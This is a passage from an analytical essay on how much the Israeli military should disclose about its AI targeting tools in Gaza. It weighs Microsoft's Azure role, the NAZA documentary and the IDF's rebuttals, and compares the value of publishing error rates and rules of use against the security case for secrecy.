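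A man could resemble a militant because he is a militant's brother or neighbour. If the fault lies in treating likeness as membership, no threshold would fix it, and lawyers could condemn the practice without seeing the rules. But a score that only prompts an analyst to begin an inquiry is very different from one that leads to a bombing after a 20-second check, and lawyers would need the rules of use, or reliable testimony about them, to know which they were judging. In a talk summary published by Bits & Bäume (2026), a German community summit, Rehak goes further and writes that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The orders commanders gave about permitted deaths might establish that, but the design of a scoring program cannot.

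*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims, including +972's, unless the military gives them full access to its systems. The same is true of the military's claim that its tools have reduced civilian casualties.

### Suppliers with rules they cannot check

Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Yet when the Guardian asked about the stored calls, the company said it had "no information" about what kind of data the military planned to keep in Azure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. The AP found that the military's agreements with Microsoft covered at least 635 subscriptions, listed under divisions, units, bases or project code words. A supplier may know from a code word which account to bill, but not what the customer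 is doing with the service.

Asking the staff who work with the customer is not a reliable substitute for public disclosure. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that Microsoft's first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this, but it would explain why the company found no breach in May and then cut off services in September.

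Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, explains why the supplier's knowledge might matter. Unit 8200 has strong reasons to collect more data after failing to foresee the 7 October attack, and courts in many democracies tend to defer to governments on national security. A company that can switch off the service may be one of the few effective checks. Berger is uneasy about this power and wants companies to state in advance what they will and won't allow. He also warns that security agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Military officials told the Israeli press that the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft acted and that the military had lost no operational capability.

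Telling a supplier more would therefore help it keep its promises, but might do little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre thinks the checks a company ought to make are impossible in Gaza, and that the only sound course is to leave. Leaving would end the supplier's involvement without revealing how the military used the data.

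### What the military chooses to publicise

The military has not kept these systems entirely secret. Human Rights Watch found two articles on the military's website, from 2020 and November 2023, that describe a tool closely resembling the Gospel, and the later one names it. Officers have also said publicly that such tools can generate as many targets in days as once took a year. The military also released video of the strike on the Hijazi family's car as publicity, along with a tally of targets hit.

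Publishing a program's name and speed reveals much less than publishing its method, so the military has not lost its right to keep other facts secret. But it can hardly argue that the Gospel's existence and purpose need protection. It also told the AP that its tools make more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". Either the military has measurements to support that statement and could release a summary of them, or it does not know that the statement is true. If the military alone chooses which facts to release, the public will hear about the tools' speed but not their mistakes.

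Some supporters of the military also want more disclosure. Zvika Klein believes the IDF is "the most humane army in the world". Yet he complained in The Jerusalem Post's *Who is responsible for answering lingering IDF questions on Gaza strikes?* that the paper had been waiting since December 2024 for details of two strikes that killed Hamas commanders and, according to reports, many civilians. The paper's correspondent asked about the two strikes at least three times. The army explained its approval procedures and said that it had no fixed casualty ratios, but it never provided the details. Klein wants a full record partly because he expects some of it to reflect well on the army, such as how often officers delayed strikes to give people more time to leave.

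Without official disclosure, the public depends on leaks. Much of what it knows about the rules for using the systems comes from the soldiers who spoke anonymously to Abraham. In *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite*, an essay about Abraham's documentary with Rachel Szor, Ben Daniel (2026) observes that people who describe possible crimes appear to face more immediate legal danger than those accused of committing them. At the time, the military was investigating how classified information had reached the filmmakers.

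### The demands that followed

Campaigners have addressed their most specific demands to Microsoft. In July 2025 a group of its investors filed a shareholder resolution asking the company to report on how well it detects and prevents customers' misuse of its products. On 7 May 2026 Access Now, Amnesty International, Fight for the Future, 7amleh and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent Microsoft's leaders a joint letter asking the company to publish the findings of its investigation, suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses, and introduce safeguards. In a post about the letter on its Deeplinks blog, *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the EFF complained that the company had still not explained exactly which services it had suspended.

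A company is easier to pressure with such demands than a military, because it has shareholders, published policies and a reputation with customers. But Microsoft's investigators never examined the military's files, so even if the company published everything they found, Chour would not know why the military targeted that car.

In a June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch demanded "immediate transparency" from states about the role of AI in their militaries' use of force and its effects on civilians. It also asked them to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they had put safeguards in place, and to develop common practices for testing, auditing and post-attack reviews. The briefing does not specify which facts a military should publish.

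### What could be disclosed

The possibilities run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Information | What it would help outsiders to judge | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | Whether the military uses a program, and what for | The military has named the Gospel and described Lavender as a database |
| Rules of use | Whether the instructions were lawful | The military has outlined its approval procedure, without thresholds or limits on civilian deaths |
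| Tested error rates | How often the program is wrong | Anonymous officers have given a figure of about 10% for Lavender |
| Record of a single strike | Why the military attacked a particular person or place | The military has released findings in some cases |
| Signals that raise a score | Whether innocent behaviour makes someone a suspect | A Unit 8200 commander's book and anonymous sources have given examples |

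Publishing the rules of use would probably benefit the public most relative to the secrecy lost. A militant who learned that the threshold was 80 would gain little without knowing his own score. A published limit on civilian deaths would be more useful to him, since he could try to stay among enough civilians that a strike would exceed it. The military could instead show such limits to a court or a parliamentary committee in private.

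Error rates are easy to misread unless the military also says what it measured. Suppose a territory has 30,000 militants and two million other people, and a program set to a high threshold flags half of the militants and 0.1% of everyone else. The list contains 15,000 militants and 2,000 others, so about 12% of it is wrong. At a lower threshold, the program flags 80% of the militants and 1% of everyone else. The list then contains 24,000 militants and 20,000 others, so about 45% of it is wrong, even though the program correctly leaves out 99% of the people who are not militants. An honest disclosure would give the share of the list that was wrong at the threshold in use and explain how the testers knew who was a militant.

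Reviews after strikes could supply some of that evidence. According to an essay in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, IEMed (2025), a responsible military would assess its strikes afterwards and use the results to correct its models, and the IDF does not appear to be trying to learn from its strikes in this way. The claim about the IDF is too sweeping, since the military did examine the Lebanon strike. The Jerusalem Post recalled that the military also reported serious errors and breaches of procedure, and dismissed two officers, after it killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. The United States disclosed failures of communication and target identification after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Militaries can evidently release a good deal about a single strike when they choose to.

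The signals are the most sensitive item, because a militant who knew them could change his behaviour. Some are already in print. Sariel's 2021 book described a "target machine" very similar to Lavender and mentioned some of the traits that Dwoskin's sources later gave. Even a complete list might explain little, because developers can publish every kind of data a machine-learning program uses without being able to explain how the program combined them to score a particular man.

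### Whether disclosure would show the scale of the killing

Ben Daniel's objection that approving strikes one at a time reveals almost nothing about total civilian deaths also applies to much of this programme. Suppose an order allows up to five expected civilian deaths per strike, and the military carries out 10,000 strikes, expecting each to kill three civilians. Every strike complies with the order, and a lawyer who read any one of the files would see only three expected deaths, but the expected total is 30,000.

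This is a serious problem for disclosure limited to single-strike records, however valuable those are to families. It is less of a problem for disclosing the rules of use, because one order can govern thousands of strikes. The military could also add up the expected civilian deaths in the target files for the strikes it carried out and publish the total, which would identify no source or individual target. The total number of dead is already fairly well known. Ben Daniel notes that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 by February 2026, and that Israeli officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. But the public doesn't know how many civilians the military expected to kill when it approved the strikes. Comparing that number with the number who died would also test the military's methods of estimation.

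The law also takes somewhat more account of scale than he suggests. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot excuse a hurried check by citing time pressure it created itself. Mimran told the AP that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single strike, whereas the military was now approving hundreds a week. Figures for the number of reviewers, the time they spent and the recommendations they rejected would let a lawyer assess the whole process.

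Disclosing only how the software works would leave out much of what Ben Daniel objects to. He recounts a conversation, first reported by Yedioth Ahronoth, from about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel takes this as evidence that AI gave leaders the means to do what they already wanted. It could equally suggest that they would have bombed on a huge scale without it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also emphasises human decisions, including authorisations to kill hundreds of civilians to kill one senior militant. If people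 set the scale, the public would learn more from the orders on permitted deaths than from a full technical description of Lavender.

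## The case for secrecy, and doubts about the reporting

The IDF's 2024 explanation, the military's longest public account of the Gospel and Lavender, defends how officers use these systems but gives no reason for keeping their thresholds and error rates secret. It does say that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and tries to hide them and its weapons among civilians, so analysts often need a lot of intelligence to identify a target. These conditions make secrecy plausible, because an enemy trying to hide would want to know what the analysts are looking for.

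### What an enemy could learn

A fighter who has read about Lavender's signals in Dwoskin's article can avoid them by leaving a WhatsApp group that includes known militants and no longer changing his phone number. Publishing the signals could also make the program less accurate, unless civilians learned to avoid them too or the developers retrained it. The earlier hypothetical list had 15,000 militants and 2,000 other people, so about 12% of it was wrong. If a third of those militants learned to avoid the signals and no one else changed their behavior, the list would shrink to 10,000 militants and 2,000 others, and about 17% of it would be wrong. The possible loss of accuracy is a good reason not to publish any more of the signals.

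A target file could reveal even more, such as that an informant had named a man or that Unit 8200 could listen to a particular phone. Hamas could then kill the informant or discard the phone. This is the usual argument for protecting "sources and methods", and some leakers evidently accept it. The soldier who told Dwoskin about live photographs from inside people's homes would not say how the military obtained them.

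Disclosing the rules on corroboration does not obviously carry the same danger. A militant who learns that analysts need two pieces of human intelligence rather than one still doesn't know who is informing on him. A very lax rule might be worth hiding, because a man who knew that soldiers checked only whether the target was male could defeat the check by giving his phone to a woman, but that is a better reason to tighten the rule than to conceal it.

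Disclosing error rates requires a little more care. The military could publish the share of the list that is wrong, which would not help a militant stay off it, without publishing the share of militants whom the program misses. The second figure is more sensitive, because a militant who knew that his chance of detection was low might take more risks.

An intelligence officer might object that an enemy can combine facts that are harmless on their own. That is possible, and outsiders have little basis for judging it. But the military has already decided that it can safely disclose a good deal. Its explanation gives 2021 as the year the Gospel entered operational use and lists the kinds of intelligence analysts draw on, including intercepted communications, human sources and captured documents.

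Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being corrected. Human Rights Watch found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The old census figures from the evacuation website would probably be of little use to Hamas, but an outside demographer could have told the military that they were out of date.

### Speed and internal review

"Technological superiority is what keeps Israel safe," Misztal told Dwoskin, and he expects faster targeting to make wars shorter and less deadly. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. If Misztal is right, civilians benefit too. But this is an argument for using the tools, and it supports secrecy only where disclosure would slow them down or help people evade them. Publishing an error rate would do neither. The war was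 also in its fifteenth month when the Post published his remark. That is not a short war, but it doesn't refute him, because nobody knows how long the war would have lasted without the software.

The military also says it already has people whose job is to catch mistakes. All its intelligence officers must follow a standard procedure that defines whom and what they may target: members of organised armed groups, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and objects that contribute effectively to military action. Lawyers also review strikes. Zlochin (2026) writes in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle, that the military deployed about 100 lawyers within hours of the 7 October attack.

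That figure helps the military's case. The military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about four a day for each lawyer, which allows nearly two hours per target in an eight-hour day. The calculation assumes that all 100 worked every day and did nothing else, but even half that time would be far longer than the 20 seconds that Abraham's sources said they often spent on a name from Lavender. But a lawyer can give sound advice about a file that names the wrong man. Data could show how well the reviewers caught such errors, but i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) noted that the military had yet to say how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations. The military could publish that number without exposing any informants.

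### Whether losing Microsoft's services did any harm

After Microsoft cut off some of the defence ministry's services in September 2025, an Israeli official told CNN that the decision had not impaired the military's operations, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. This is reasonable evidence that the military could cope without one supplier, especially as Unit 8200 had reportedly backed up its data and could turn to other cloud companies. It isn't conclusive, because admitting any damage would have encouraged campaigners to pressure Amazon and Google next.

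The remark is much weaker evidence of whether the Guardian's article did any harm. A military can rent servers elsewhere, but people will still know that someone may be storing their calls. If militants became more careful on the phone after August 2025, the unit would have lost intelligence even without losing any computing capacity. Many of them probably already assumed that Israel was listening, so the loss may have been small.

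### What the law requires a state to publish

No treaty expressly requires a state to publish its weapons reviews or its targeting methods. The closest provision is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful but allows it to keep the result secret. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only makes recommendations, and Israel has not joined the Protocol. The 1949 Geneva Conventions and customary law, including the rule of proportionality, do bind Israel, but they mainly govern how it may fight, not what it must tell the public.

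Human rights law comes closer to requiring disclosure. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, advised in its General Comment 36 (2018) that states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets. Israel has ratified the Covenant but denies that it applies outside Israeli territory, and the committee's comments do not bind states.

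Disclosure to a court is a separate matter. Dwoskin noted that South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. The court can ask a state for documents and formally record a refusal, but it cannot seize them.

### How secrecy weakens the evidence

Most of the people who have explained how soldiers used Lavender spoke anonymously, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without approval. Readers can't find out what post a witness held, or whether he read the order he describes or heard about it from a colleague. The reporters may know, but publishing those details could identify him.

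The military cites this anonymity as a reason to disbelieve the sources. In its first statement on *NAZA*, the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the film's interviewees had even served in the military. Viewers can't verify this, in large part because of the state's own secrecy rules. The military's side also relies on unnamed people, including the intelligence official who defended the tools to Dwoskin.

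### What *NAZA* added

*NAZA*, Abraham and Szor's documentary for the Guardian, premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage, and in practice means the number of civilians a strike is likely to kill. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years, and that most were intelligence officers "working behind screens". The film shows the soldiers' faces only as outlines and distorts their voices, according to The Film Verdict.

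Much of the subject was already familiar, and the directors say they had published some of the testimony almost as soon as they heard it. The 24 witnesses may therefore include some of the six officers in Abraham's article on Lavender, so the two figures can't be added to get 30 separate witnesses.

The film mainly adds recorded first-person testimony and a stronger claim about intent. One officer describes hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the bombing. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters that another speaks of "mass killing on an industrial scale". Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated and intentional.

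This claim goes much further than saying that officers skipped checks. The officer's remark is evidence of what he understood the objective to be, but establishing what Israel's leaders intended would also require knowing what they ordered and why. The military replied that genocide requires a specific intent to destroy a group, which "never existed", and that an interviewee's opinion could not prove otherwise. The accusation doesn't depend on the film, however, since a UN commission of inquiry had already concluded in 2025 that Israel committed genocide, a finding that Israel rejects.

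The witnesses' motives also affect how far to trust them. Abraham said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources are either whistleblowers or people who talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. Someone proud of his work has little reason to invent a crime, although he may exaggerate his own part in it.

### The military's reply

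On 1 October the military issued a detailed rebuttal. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists its seven points. In some, the military repeats its earlier position on AI and Lavender. In others, it answers particular claims about civilian deaths. It also denies that it ignores the aftermath of its strikes, saying that its assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

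The military also complained about the filmmakers' methods. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports the military's claim that the filmmakers had not put the allegations to it beforehand and had refused to give it a copy, so it based its reply partly on the account of a representative who attended a screening. If so, the filmmakers skipped an ordinary step that might have caught errors. The military added that the film gives no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. Such details might identify a source, but without them outsiders cannot look for the strikes.

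The sharpest factual dispute is over an interviewee's claim that the military approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) covered the claim soon after the premiere. The military says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza with an expected toll anywhere near that. Both sides might be sincere, if the witness saw an early estimate that planners later reduced. But the public evidence consists of an anonymous allegation and a flat denial, so I would not rely on the claim.

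Another dispute is about fixed limits on civilian deaths. A person in the film says that officers could risk 20 civilians to kill a junior operative and 200 to kill a senior commander. The military denies that its binding directives ever automatically authorised such risks. It had similarly told the New York Times that commanders must assess the proportionality of every strike. A military official suggested that the interviewee had confused permission with an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior officer has to approve the strike.

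A rule about who may approve a strike is different from permission to kill a certain number of civilians. Suppose a colonel may approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and a general must decide on anything above that. The colonel should still refuse a strike that would kill 15 people for a trivial gain. But if he approves 99 of every 100 cases below the threshold, his subordinates will reasonably conclude that 20 deaths are allowed. An outsider would need the wording of the orders and the number of refusals to tell whether the threshold works as a rule about approval or as a permission.

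### What the witnesses could have known

In i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), the official divided the targeting process into seven stages. Besides approvals by an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander, the stages include planning the weapon and timing, a last check just before the strike, and a review afterwards by a separate unit. According to the official, who had not seen the full film, all the interviewees worked at the first stage, intelligence analysis. They might remember a high estimate of civilian deaths without knowing that others had later reduced it.

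Planners can reduce collateral damage. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* that, for example, attacking a building from one side might put a neighbouring building in the blast area, while an attack from the other side might face open ground. Zlochin cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the military's assessment process, as saying it was meant to reduce casualties by changing weapons, warning residents or cancelling strikes. Zlochin accuses Abraham of blurring the stages by saying that intelligence officers who can hear babies crying "still order another strike", when such officers do not make the final decision.

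The Guardian replied that some of the interviewees had taken part in several stages, including final approval. It said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. Maariv put the total at more than 100 sources. Zlochin counters that the newspaper's own headlines called the witnesses intelligence officers. This contradicts the reply less than he suggests, because if 20 of the 24 were intelligence officers, the other four could still have approved strikes. But "some" is vague, and so is the "clearance" that one officer said he gave. He may have authorised the bombing, or only confirmed that the target was at home.

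The criticism weakens some claims much more than others. It seriously weakens the claim about the alleged 500-civilian strike, because an analyst may well not know what a lawyer advised or what a commander finally expected. But soldiers check Lavender's output at the intelligence stages, so intelligence officers are the best witnesses to whether their colleagues spent 20 seconds on a name or skipped corroboration. This would be true even if the official were right about all 24.

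### The demand for prosecutions

Prime Minister Netanyahu sought to have the sources prosecuted. On 11 October 2026 he wrote to the head of the military, the head of the Shin Bet security agency and the attorney general, telling them to identify everyone who appeared in the film or was otherwise involved in it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, saw a copy of the letter and reported in *Netanyahu demands criminal probe into Israeli soldiers featured in Gaza documentary* (2026) that he wanted them investigated for security offences, criminal defamation and harm to state interests. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* also reported the demand. According to Common Dreams, the government also threatened to revoke the directors' citizenship.

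Netanyahu alleged that the participants had disclosed highly classified information, which fits poorly with the military's doubt about whether they had served at all. The letter suggests that Netanyahu thought some of them knew what they were talking about, but it doesn't confirm the film's accusations, since a witness can mix real secrets with false claims.

The military said that all soldiers, including the interviewees, must report internally any violation they witness. That duty suits a soldier who sees a colleague break the rules, but it is much less useful to one who objects to the rules themselves, because he would be complaining to the institution that wrote them. Prosecutions would also make the next witness less likely to speak, or more likely to leave out the dates and places that would let others check his story.
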